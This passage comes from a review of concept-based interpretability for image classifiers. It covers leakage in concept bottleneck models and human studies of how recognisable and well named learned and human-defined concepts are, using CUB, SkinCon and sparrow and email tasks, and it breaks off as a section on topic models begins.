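H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can reduce the error only by putting more of the label information that C lacks into R. This guarantees sufficiency but not localisation, which Espinosa Zarlenga expects because networks tend to learn simpler solutions first.

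The main test compared the CBM with 22 CUB concepts (47.61% accuracy) and its leaky version with 500 unlabelled units (73.31% accuracy). Their ROC-AUC for the named concepts was almost the same, at 93.90% and 93.65%. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species and found that the two models shared 4.31 of them on average. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the CBM.

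The leaky model also became more accurate as true values replaced its scores. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the non-leaky model was with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the extra term, corrections didn't make the same leaky design any more accurate. Leakage can therefore ruin interventions when training does nothing to prevent that, but it doesn't have to.

Interventions are also harder to interpret because a model can respond well to corrections even when the scores it displays are a fairly poor guide to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga took 22 units of a black-box network and trained the network with the extra term, but never penalised the units for disagreeing with the concept labels. Correcting these units still improved the network's predictions, even though the units' ROC-AUC was only 80.8%.

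### How much a partial explanation explains

The same five concepts have the largest weights in both models, but this doesn't show that the models reach their predictions in the same way. They score the named concepts about equally well, so the extra 25.7 points of accuracy almost certainly come from the 500 unlabelled units. Each of those units could have a small weight and still affect the result, because there are so many of them and their activations may be large. Measuring contributions, as the NCC does, would be a more direct test than comparing weights.

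Espinosa Zarlenga describes these measures as proxies and uses them because earlier critics of leakage did. The results are good evidence against the claim that leakage always damages concept accuracy or corrections. They don't show whether people understand the leaky model, because nobody asked people to read its explanations or predict its outputs, and the corrections came from stored labels rather than from people. The critics' experiments have the same limitation. Saralajew and colleagues show that displayed scores can omit much of what drives a prediction, but they don't show how much this misleads people who use the scores.

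Espinosa Zarlenga's strongest practical point is that a partial explanation can still be useful. Experts often explain their own judgements incompletely, and a non-leaky model with the same 22 concepts would list no more reasons while misidentifying more than half the birds. If the named concepts are accurate and corrections to them work, a birdwatcher might reasonably prefer the leaky model. The risk is that nobody can read the unlabelled units. If they respond to the water behind a gull, the list of concepts will look just as convincing, and the error may appear only when someone photographs a gull on land. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general.

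It matters a great deal where the extra information sits. In a CEM it is inside vectors that carry the names of concepts, so readers may credit it to those concepts. A separate channel makes it easier to account for. Havasi and colleagues built a CBM with additional yes-or-no units that people can include in a prediction or leave out. With incomplete concept sets, it matched the accuracy of a leaky joint CBM, and corrections to the named concepts remained effective. The design also yields an estimate of how complete the named concepts are:

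completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

When only crown and bill are named for the eight species, this is 2 bits out of 3, or 0.67. Saralajew and colleagues likewise accept that some leakage can be benign, and ask researchers to locate it before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. For the model with 22 concepts, that would mean reporting 48% beside 73%, so that readers know how much accuracy is possible with the named concepts alone.

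## Can people recognise and name learned concepts?

Nobody showed people the 500 unlabelled units in Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model, so we don't know whether anyone could have interpreted them. Studies of several other kinds of learned concept have found that people generally see a pattern in the pictures that activate a concept most strongly. It is less clear whether they recognise these patterns as readily as human-defined concepts, or whether the names people give them are right.

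### Four tests

In an intruder test, a person sees several pictures that activate a concept and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. For example, four photographs might show birds with striped chests and a fifth might show a bird with a plain chest. People can find the intruder reliably only if the other pictures visibly have something in common, so the test measures whether people can recognise a concept, even if they can't name it. The idea comes from research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur together.

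In a naming test, people look at the four striped chests and either write a name, such as "stripes", or choose one from a list. This is a stricter test of legibility because people can sense a pattern without knowing what to call it. Choosing a name is easier than writing one, but the list may not contain the right word.

Researchers can also measure how often people give a concept the same name. The concept has one obvious reading if nine out of ten people write "stripes", but not if their answers are "stripes", "sparrow" and "twigs". Agreement is evidence only of legibility, not of faithfulness, because all ten people could write "stripes" when the concept actually responds to the dry grass behind the birds.

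The fourth test, forward simulation, measures whether people can use the whole explanation. They see a photograph with its concept scores and predict which species the model will choose. A good classifier is usually right, so a birdwatcher could do well by ignoring the explanation and naming the bird unless the test includes some pictures that the model gets wrong.

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues used the first three kinds of test on ACE, an early clustering method. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, repeated them with 30 participants and a different method of finding concepts. Participants found the intruder among five pictures 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All of them could label the concepts, and on every question more than 91% agreed with a label someone else had given. Agreement was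 lowest for concepts from dog breeds.

These results are good, but they had no baseline. The intruders came from other concepts, so people could spot them easily even if the learned concept were rather vague. For example, zebra stripes would stand out among soap bubbles.

### Annotated, learned and random concepts in one test

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the comparisons missing elsewhere. Its model, BotCL, learns a fixed number of concepts while it learns to classify, without concept labels. For each concept, it computes a map of where the concept appears in the picture and a score between 0 and 1. A linear label predictor uses only the scores. Besides accuracy, the training rewards each concept for picking out similar things in different pictures and for differing from the other concepts.

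Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk looked at pictures with the concept's region highlighted. They chose phrases from a fixed list to describe the region, or answered "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. Twenty participants judged each concept learned from handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and 30 judged each concept learned from CUB. Wang and colleagues also ran the test on the same pictures with regions they had annotated by hand and with random scribbles.

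They calculated three measures from the answers:

- The concept discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them".
- Concept consistency is the share of pairs of answers that match exactly. If four people answer "head", "head", "head" and "wing", three of the six pairs match, so the consistency is 0.5.
- Mutual information between concepts measures how similar the answers for one concept are to the answers for another. Lower is better, because a high value means that people describe several concepts in the same way.

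These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dataset | Concepts | Discovery rate (higher is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Mutual information (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Annotated | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.838 (0.150) | 0.071 (0.047) |
| MNIST | BotCL | 0.825 (0.288) | 0.581 (0.274) | 0.199 (0.072) |
| MNIST | Random | 0.122 (0.070) | 0.163 (0.074) | 0.438 (0.039) |
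| CUB | Annotated | 0.949 (0.115) | 0.595 (0.113) | 0.512 (0.034) |
| CUB | BotCL | 0.874 (0.156) | 0.530 (0.116) | 0.549 (0.036) |
| CUB | Random | 0.212 (0.081) | 0.198 (0.039) | 0.574 (0.031) |

The learned concepts were much easier to recognise than random scribbles and somewhat harder than the annotated regions. On CUB, people saw something consistent in the learned concepts 87% of the time, against 95% for the annotated regions, and they agreed on a name almost as often. Consistency was 0.530 for the learned concepts and 0.595 for the annotated regions. If one phrase dominates and the other answers are scattered, this means that about 73% and 77% of the people who saw something chose the dominant phrase. "None of them" evidently doesn't count as a match, since it made up 79% of the answers for scribbles on CUB and would have pushed the scribbles' consistency above 0.6.

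The gap was wider on digits, where the same calculation gives 76% for the learned concepts and 92% for the annotated ones. The discovery rate also varied a lot, so people probably found some learned concepts much harder to recognise than others. One learned concept seems to respond to the absence of the stroke that would close the top of a 7 into a circle and make it look like a 9. This is a sensible way to tell the two digits apart, but few people would think of a missing line as a property of a 7.

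BotCL does less well on the third measure. On CUB it scores 0.549, which is closer to the scribbles (0.574) than to the annotated regions (0.512). People could usually name what they saw, but they seem to have given similar names to different concepts. Even the annotated regions scored worse on CUB than on MNIST, perhaps because a short list of phrases can't distinguish many parts of a bird.

The annotated regions are also an unusually strong baseline because people drew them, so they contain none of the mistakes a model makes when detecting human-defined concepts. The model that Saralajew and colleagues tested often detected wing concepts from the head, and participants who saw those regions would presumably have answered "head". So although BotCL's concepts are slightly less legible than regions marked by a person, they might be more legible than human-defined concepts as a CBM detects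 them. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### One learned method against another

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) uses BotCL as the baseline for a newer method, LCBM. This team is not the one that developed M-CBM. LCBM also learns its concepts without labels, but it gives each one a vector of 128 numbers as well as a yes-or-no value, somewhat like a CEM.

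Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about BotCL's. In one task, they picked the picture that didn't belong from a set of five. In another, they saw four pictures of a concept and chose a fifth that belonged with them. In the third, they named the concept in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". To compare the names, De Santis and colleagues turned them into vectors with a language model and measured how close the vectors were, so that "dog" and "puppy" would count as near agreement.

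People did better with LCBM's concepts. They were up to 25% more accurate at finding the intruder and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set, and the similarity of the names they gave the concepts was up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest differences. Each participant also answered only three questions per task about each method, if the tasks had equal numbers of questions.

The study shows that some learned concepts are much easier to recognise than others, so a result for one method doesn't apply to learned concepts in general. It included no human-defined concepts. BotCL came close to annotated regions on CUB in its own study, but the two studies used different pictures, questions and participants, so we can't combine their results to conclude that LCBM's concepts are easier to recognise than human-defined ones.

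*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also compares two kinds of learned representation: single neurons, which can respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns, and features from dictionary learning.

### Learned concepts against a language model's list

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) compared learned concepts with concepts listed by a language model in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. Their unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM) uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find recurring patterns in a trained network's activations. For each picture, it keeps only the most active patterns, on average 42 out of 3,000 on ImageNet.

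Ten people with a background in machine learning each judged 20 pairs of explanations, one from UCBM and one from the label-free CBM. Every explanation showed five concepts, each with a name and example pictures. Participants found UCBM's explanation more comprehensible in about 65 to 70% of cases and the label-free CBM's in about 15%. The proportions were similar in the 20% of cases where both models had misclassified the picture.

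This test measures preference. Participants didn't have to find an intruder, name a concept or predict an output, so they could have preferred an explanation they misunderstood. But they did cite relevance to the prediction as a reason in 66.5% of cases, and relevance to the image and informativeness in 55% each.

Schrodi and colleagues also checked 11 example explanations from each model by hand. Of the 55 concepts UCBM listed, 49 were visible in the picture, compared with 14 of the label-free CBM's 55. For a photograph of a broom near a lake, the label-free CBM listed "mellow, flute-like sound". People can understand that phrase, but it doesn't help explain a picture of a broom. UCBM may have done better mainly because its concepts applied to the picture, rather than because each was easier to recognise. A person choosing concepts for an image classifier would probably leave out sounds,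 so the result is weak evidence about human-defined concepts.

### A name is a hypothesis

People can recognise a pattern and still name it wrongly. A name given to a concept after training is a hypothesis about when the concept will be active. If the name is "truck", the concept should respond to trucks and nothing else, including in pictures that nobody looked at when choosing the name. One concept in LCBM seems to represent trucks, judging by the pictures that activate it most strongly, but it was also active for a photograph of a turtle. It counted against the label "turtle", though the model still classified the picture correctly.

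*Discover-then-Name* asked people about recognition and naming separately. Its method, DN-CBM, names each SAE feature with a word from a list of 20,000 common English words. In an internal survey, 22 people saw this word with the 12 pictures that most strongly activated the feature, four from each of three datasets. They gave one rating from 1 to 5 for whether the pictures shared a recognisable concept, and another for whether the word described it. The survey covered 15 SAE features and, for comparison, nine single neurons from CLIP. Both the features and the neurons included some whose word fitted well, some moderately and some badly, according to CLIP.

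Participants rated the SAE features as more consistent than the neurons, and generally as better named. Features whose names fit poorly tended to have less consistent pictures, so some of them may not correspond to anything people recognise. Other features were clearly consistent but had the wrong name. The ratings may be somewhat generous, because participants saw the name beside the pictures and could look for what it described.

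The names also depend on the list of words they are drawn from. DN-CBM named two features "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. It labelled them with those longer phrases once the list included them. When "bridge" was missing from the list, it named the features "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of the two kinds. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would expect the feature to respond to trams and tiled houses as well.

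*Discover-then-Name* also tests the names more directly, on photographs of scenes labelled for 102 attributes. The score for each photograph is the number of attributes that are both labelled and predicted, divided by the number that are labelled, predicted or both. The named features scored 18.3%, while using CLIP to match photographs directly to the attribute names scored 22.0%. Some of the errors therefore probably come from CLIP, but using learned features didn't help.

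In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main ideas of DN-CBM but got weaker results. They found that many active features did not match their assigned names, and concluded that the explanations lacked faithfulness.

Using a stronger model to write the names helps only partly. Schrodi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the nine image crops that best matched each concept and asked for a description of a few words. Many descriptions were good, but many were poor, especially for abstract concepts. GPT-4o named one concept "motorcycle racing", although its crops included a cyclist and a baseball player. The researchers suspect that this concept responds to safety equipment. GPT-4o named another "ocean textures", although its crops looked more like a starry sky. The researchers corrected such names or wrote new ones by hand. The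 quality of a name depends on the ability of the namer as well as on the feature, as with M-CBM, where a weaker model wrote vaguer names.

Automatic labels can also be wrong when the concepts are named in advance. Debole and colleagues found that, on some tasks, labels from vision-language models differed considerably from those of experts. But the name of a human-defined concept at least determines what counts as a mistake. If a model marks "striped chest" on a plain bird, the score is wrong, whereas if a learned feature named "striped chest" responds to a plain bird, the name may be wrong and a better one might describe the feature exactly.

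One way to test a learned concept's name is to remove the thing it refers to from an image and check whether the concept's score falls. Schrodi and colleagues edited a saw blade out of a photograph, and the score of the concept that seemed to represent saw blades fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. This supports the name, though the score didn't fall to zero. They report a handful of such edits, with similar results for an ostrich's head and a rabbit's ears.

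### The strongest examples

Most of these studies chose their pictures from those that activate a concept most strongly, which can make the concept look much clearer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active in 1,000 pictures. The ten strongest all show trucks, so people name it "truck" and easily find an intruder. But only 300 of the 1,000 pictures show a truck, and the dataset contains 1,200 pictures of trucks. The intruder test would not measure the name's precision (30% of the pictures that activate the feature show a truck) or its recall (25% of the truck pictures activate the feature).

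The pictures that activate a concept most strongly can also suggest an exaggerated version of it. LCBM learned to add two handwritten digits, and one of its concepts corresponds to the digit 9. The top pictures for this concept all contain two nines. Someone who saw only those might name it "two nines", which would be wrong for most of the pictures in which the concept matters.

A fairer test would include pictures that activate the concept weakly and pictures that resemble strong examples but don't activate it. People would then have to find where the concept stops applying, which they need to know when they read an explanation of an ordinary picture. LCBM's completion task comes closest, because participants decide whether a new picture belongs. But the correct answers, like the pictures in LCBM's intruder task, came from the small set that activates each concept most strongly.

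### Few concepts, many answers

Adding participants doesn't make up for testing only a few concepts. The 22 people in the DN-CBM survey give a fairly good idea of how legible its 15 SAE features are, but the SAE has 8,192 features. Five of the 15 represent a middle group of 4,192. Even if all five had been clear, about 45% of that group could still be unclear, because five features drawn at random from such a group would all be clear about one time in twenty.

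Schrodi and colleagues looked at more concepts but without outside participants. They drew 100 of UCBM's ImageNet concepts at random and inspected the nine crops that activated each one most strongly. They judged that 88 had a single meaning and 12 mixed unrelated things. With a sample of this size, the true share of mixed concepts could plausibly be from 7% to 20%, and inspecting crops with weaker activations might reveal more.

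Graziani and colleagues describe such a mixture. A direction that their method found for police vans responded to tyres, police markings and the chests of dogs. They grouped the pictures again, which separated the van from the dog and gave two concepts that people could name. A study that tests only concepts cleaned up in this way measures how interpretable those concepts are, which may differ from how interpretable the features the model originally used are.

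### Legibility and accuracy on the same concepts

Of these studies, only the BotCL study compares learned concepts directly with human-defined ones. It doesn't show whether the more accurate set is easier to interpret, because Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for a classifier based on their annotated regions. BotCL correctly identified 74.0% of the birds in CUB, slightly more than the 73.1% of a comparable black-box model. None of the studies asked participants to predict a model's output.

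Other comparisons include both accuracy and some measure of legibility, but their results differ. LCBM was much more accurate than BotCL on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes (57.8% against 33.6%), and people found its concepts easier to recognise. UCBM was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the label-free CBM on ImageNet, and people preferred its explanations. In both cases the methods differ in many ways, so the higher accuracy and the greater legibility may have separate causes. For example, LCBM's vectors can carry information about the label that people don't see in the example pictures.

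On a simpler task, telling odd from even digits, BotCL was slightly more accurate than LCBM (98.0% against 97.3%). De Santis and colleagues measured how well each model's concepts matched the ten digits using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. LCBM scored 0.88 and BotCL 0.47. So although the two models were almost equally accurate, BotCL's concepts were much further from the ones a person would use.

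Wang and colleagues found something similar on artificial images in which five shapes determine the labels. They compared BotCL with k-means clustering, using 15 concepts for each, and measured purity, the extent to which a concept covers only one shape. BotCL was more accurate than clustering (99.8% against 74.7%) and covered the shapes more completely, but its concepts were less pure (0.744 against 0.978). The test involved no participants, but a concept that mixes shapes would probably be harder to name.

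All these figures describe the accuracy of a whole model, whereas people judge concepts one at a time. A model can contain clear concepts that contribute almost nothing. One of BotCL's concepts covers birds' feet, which are easy to recognise. When Wang and colleagues switched it off and searched for the pictures most similar to a given bird, the results stayed the same, since nearly all birds have feet. A study could link recognition to accuracy more closely by testing whether the concepts that contribute most to correct predictions are easier or harder for people to recognise than the others.

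Byrman and colleagues came closest to changing how interpretable a model's concepts are while keeping the rest of the model similar. They modified DN-CBM so that its features matched their names better, then tested the new concepts with people. Participants found them more interpretable, and the difference was statistically significant, but the model became slightly less accurate.

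## How interpretable are human-defined concepts in practice?

A striped chest is easy to picture, whereas a reader has to work out what a feature named "lisbon" responds to. But a concept can be hard to use even when its name is clear. The training labels for "striped chest" may be wrong, the model may detect stripes poorly, and the reader may have to check the concept alongside a hundred others.

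### One list of labels for a whole species

CUB's majority-vote labels are the same for every picture of a species, and they match the workers' labels for individual pictures only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues trace the mismatch to three causes.

One problem is that parts of the bird are sometimes hidden. A sparrow photographed from behind keeps the label "striped chest" if most pictures of its species show the stripes. Agreement is lower for details that are often out of view, such as those of the tail, than for overall colour and size.

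Majority voting also produces wrong labels when birds of the same species look different. Suppose 60% of the pictures show males with black backs and 40% show females with brown backs. The vote labels every bird as having a black back and not a brown one, so each female gets two wrong labels. If the pictures split 40%, 35% and 25% between three colours, no colour has a majority, so no bird is labelled with its real colour.

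The third cause is mistakes by the workers. Only one worker labelled each picture, and some workers recorded details of the body and tail in photographs that show just the head.

In 64 to 65% of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present but the species label marks it as absent. Hidden parts normally cause the opposite conflict, unless the worker guesses, so a large share of the conflicts probably occurs because the vote discards minority colours and patterns.

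This makes concept accuracy on CUB hard to interpret. A model that exactly matched the worker's annotations of each picture would score about 82% against the species labels, while CBMs trained on those labels score about 95%. The vote corrects some of the workers' mistakes, so a careful observer might beat 82%. But a model that scores 95% almost certainly also marks concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Someone who compares its explanation with the photograph will find errors that were scored as correct.

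### Concepts that are harder to detect than the label

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and uses them to identify the room. This is less plausible if the network finds toilets harder to recognise than bathrooms. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a linear predictor for each named concept on the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. It scored concepts and classes by average precision, which is high when pictures with a property rank above pictures without it, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common properties were comparable.

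The median score was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its species. The median for a general collection of objects, parts, colours and textures was 7.6%, and the median for the types of scene that researchers use them to explain was 37.5%. The scene type "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation scored from 9.6% ("screen door") to 39.9% ("toilet").

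These figures may exaggerate the difference. The class scores came from networks trained to recognise the classes, while the concept scores came from only linear predictors on general-purpose activations. However, activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. Noisy concept labels would also lower a predictor's score even when it identified the concept correctly. Still, if a network recognises bathrooms much more easily than screen doors, it can reduce its concept error by predicting the door from the room, much as the models in the CUB audit predicted wing patterns from the head.

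A familiar word can also stand for different things inside a model, depending on which pictures define it, so people can agree on a word before training and still not know what the model measures under that label. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same method to explain one scene classifier twice, with concept labels from a different image collection each time. With one collection, the main concepts for an ice hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With the other, they were "plaything" and "road". For 32 concepts, they also compared the two directions, one from each collection, that represented the concept in the network's activations. The directions generally detected their concepts fairly well, but the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

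### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues then recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each ten pictures. Three groups marked the concepts they saw in each picture, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The interface used these marks to calculate a score for each of four types of scene, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

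| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per picture | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column takes each participant's answer to be the scene that scored highest based on their marks. Guessing would give 25%. Perfect marks would give 100%, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the true concepts led to the model's prediction. Mistakes in recognising ordinary named concepts therefore lowered the score by more than 35 percentage points. The concept groups' advantage over example pictures was at most 4.8 points, which is small given how widely individual participants varied.

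Participants also saw how the share of predictions explained correctly changed with the number of concepts, then chose how many they would want in an explanation. Given five options, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. This limit seems to reflect what people will tolerate more than what they can do well, since recognition had already dropped by 15 points between 8 and 32 concepts. Both a CBM with CUB's 112 concepts and a model with learned concepts can stay under the limit by using only a few concepts for each prediction.

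### Lists written by language models

People who choose concepts for an image classifier usually choose things that are visible in an image. In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason to prefer experts' lists of concepts to language models' lists. They also argue that experts' lists can be short enough to make errors easy to analyse, and that in medicine people trust concepts more when they come from pathologists.

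For skin disease, both experts and a language model have supplied concepts. *SkinCon* (2023) is a set of pictures that experts labelled with concepts such as "ulcer", "scar" and "telangiectasia" (small, widened blood vessels). A concept model using 22 of these matched or exceeded the original network's performance. In *Language in a Bottle*, GPT-3 wrote the phrases, and the one with the most weight for dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, was "generally not painful". CLIP can score any photograph for that phrase, but a photograph can't show whether a growth hurts. The leading phrase for the arctic tern was about where the bird breeds, and one for a South African daisy gave the scientific name of the dandelion. De Santis and colleagues mention "spicy" and "loud" as other concepts that an image can't show.

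A model can misuse concepts even when an expert chose them. In *SkinCon*, the model used "scar" as evidence that a growth was benign, although skin cancers can return near the scar from an earlier removal. A dermatologist can notice this problem because "scar" names something visible. But most patients probably wouldn't understand "telangiectasia", so whether a human-defined concept is understandable depends on the reader.

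*Language in a Bottle* also reports what people thought of the generated phrases. For 20 classes in each of 11 datasets, Yang and colleagues took the five phrases with the most weight and showed each to three annotators. They measured two things:

- Factuality is the share of ten pictures of the class that the phrase describes, according to the annotators.
- Groundability is the share of the ten pictures with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase that it describes, again according to the annotators.

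On average, a phrase described only two or three of ten pictures of its own class (24.0% factuality) and one or two of the ten pictures that CLIP matched to it most closely (14.1% groundability). Annotators judged 4.8% of the phrases non-visual and 8.0% nonsensical, and 10.2% contained words they didn't know. Non-visual phrases, such as those about pain or breeding grounds, are evidently less common than phrases that refer to something visible but don't fit the pictures.

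Yang and colleagues conclude that the phrases are largely understandable, visual and factual. The first two claims seem fair, but 24.0% is weak support for the third. The test may explain some of the low scores, since the annotators were not specialists and some pictures were tiny. The researchers also selected phrases partly for how well they separated the classes. When they picked phrases at random instead, groundability rose to 22.5%, and they suggest that CLIP has more trouble with the specific phrases their method tends to select.

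On ImageNet, GPT-3's phrases scored higher on both measures than phrases taken from dictionary definitions and Wikipedia. People wrote those texts, but not as lists of visual concepts. The study didn't test concepts that people had chosen for the task, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 writes better concepts than a knowledgeable person would.

A model can score even well-chosen concepts inaccurately. Selvaraj and colleagues used CLIP to score CUB's 312 human-defined attributes and predicted the species from the scores. Species accuracy was 75.84%, but concept accuracy was only 24.43%. This must be a stricter measure than the usual share of correct yes-or-no answers, on which a model can do well by marking every attribute as absent. CLIP tended to assign the bird's main colour to all its parts, so a mostly red bird with black wings might score highly for "red wings". Training an extra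 layer on a few human-labelled examples per species raised concept accuracy to 63.53% with the same list of concepts. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) likewise added expert labels, for as little as 1% of the data, and obtained more accurate concepts than methods that rely only on vision-language models.

### Two studies of people working with a model

In their email and sparrow studies, Bogani and colleagues tested whether human-defined concepts help people make decisions. The studies had 363 and 342 participants, and each participant worked in one of four conditions:

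- No support: the participant saw only the email or photograph.
- Label only: the participant also saw the model's prediction.
- Fixed concepts: the participant saw the prediction and six boxes, coloured blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others.
- Editable concepts: the participant could also click on a box to change it and see whether the prediction changed.

Each participant classified ten items without learning which answers were right. The model was right about eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

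| Condition | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. With sparrows, people did significantly better with either kind of concept support than with no support, but not with the label alone. Neither kind of concept support was significantly better than the label alone, however, so the results don't show a clear advantage for concepts. Even with concepts, people were only two or three points more accurate than the model.

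The concepts helped in different cases for sparrows and emails, which the averages don't show. When the model was right about a sparrow, participants who saw concepts were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only the label. With emails, the concepts helped when the model was wrong. Participants who saw fixed concepts were then correct 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, so the concepts seem to have helped some people reject bad predictions.

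Participants in the editable condition changed 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22% for emails. They also changed 5% of the correct values for sparrows and 9% for emails. Most of the model's concept errors remained, partly because about a third of these participants never changed anything.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded the sparrow participants who never made a change, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than with the label only. However, the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned, because people who click on the boxes may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement for emails.

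Their regression results make that defence less convincing. Compared with the label alone, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.39 for sparrows and 1.15 for emails. Excluding the people who never made a change raised these figures to about 1.91 and 1.41, as we would expect if the more careful participants were the ones who made changes.

Wrong concepts can also mislead people when the prediction is right. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, participants who couldn't edit the concepts tended to reject correct predictions more often as the number of wrong concepts increased, while those who could edit them showed no such tendency. The trends differed significantly, but the effect was small and no bird had more than two wrong concepts. In both studies, participants who had made changes were less inclined than those in the label-only group to agree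 that the model could outperform a novice.

### Why the sparrow concepts may have helped more

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and can easily tell whether each concept is present. Stripes on a sparrow's chest are easy to see, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is a matter of judgement. When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they initially agreed on 90% of the concept values for sparrows and 74% for emails. If a participant's definition of "operational tone" differs from the model's, a correction that is right by the participant's definition can move the prediction away from the correct answer.

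The studies can't show that clear concepts made the difference, because the tasks differed in other ways, including how familiar they were. Most people read emails every day, but few have compared these two sparrows. Participants gave the highest possible confidence rating for 25% of emails and 12% of sparrows, so they had more reason to want help with the sparrows.

The instructions may matter even more, because participants who saw concepts also received a description of each one and learned which class it indicated. For example, they learned that a yellow or orange chest suggests Le Conte's sparrow. The other participants saw only three example pictures of each species. The instructions could therefore have improved the concept groups' accuracy even if the coloured boxes had been useless. The email groups received similar instructions, but most people probably already knew that pressure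 to act quickly is suspicious.

The researchers also chose sparrow photographs in which every relevant body part was visible, and checked the concept labels by hand. This removed much of the noise that CUB normally contains. For the emails, they removed senders' names and addresses, which people would normally use to spot fraud. Humans had named the email concepts, but language models had produced most of the labels used to train the model on them.

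Bogani and colleagues also excluded a larger share of recruits from the sparrow study (38%) than from the email study (9%), mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of the sparrow participants who failed a check were in the group without support. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was.

Even the sparrow concepts were less well defined than they looked. Bogani and colleagues had changed the concepts' names to make them easier to understand, but the encoder learned "crested head" from CUB's labels for a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" from labels for the nape (the back of the neck). Participants could therefore check a bird for a crest when the model had learned to detect the colour of its crown.

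### A lower bar for learned concepts

Researchers often compare learned concepts with an ideal version of human-defined ones, in which "striped chest" is active exactly when a person would see stripes. The regions that Wang and colleagues annotated by hand for the BotCL study are close to this ideal, and people found them somewhat easier to recognise than learned concepts. The human-defined concepts in a CBM trained on CUB are further from the ideal, so learned concepts could be harder to understand than the annotated regions and still be more useful than the human-defined concepts in a real model.

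Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Ramaswamy and colleagues included learned concepts, so their studies don't show whether any learned set meets this lower standard. Learned concepts avoid some of the problems, since they need no majority vote and usually come from patterns that the network already detects. But people would have just as much trouble checking 32 learned concepts as 32 named ones, and a wrong name would mislead them in the same way as "crested head". Human-defined concepts are also easier to repair in one respect. People know what "striped chest" should mean, so they can relabel the pictures and retrain the model, whereas with a learned concept they first have to find out what it detects.

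## Do accuracy and legibility rise together?

If more accurate models usually had more legible features, accuracy would be a useful guide to legibility on average, even if it were weak evidence about any one set of concepts. An early comparison of image networks found this pattern, but most later experiments, and an older one on text, found no relation or a negative one.

### Topic models

The topic models in the intruder test learn their concepts from text. Each concept, called a topic, is a group of words, and the model represents every article as a mixture of topics. In one topic learned from the *New York Times*, the most probable words are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting".

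Held-out likelihood is the usual measure of how well these models predict. Researchers set some articles aside, fit the model to the rest, and calculate the probability the model gives to the words in the set-aside articles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article is 70% art and 30% politics, and that "museum" has a probability of 2% in the art topic and 0.1% in the politics topic. The model then gives "museum" a probability of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or 1.43%. Held-out likelihood rises when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that appear in the articles.

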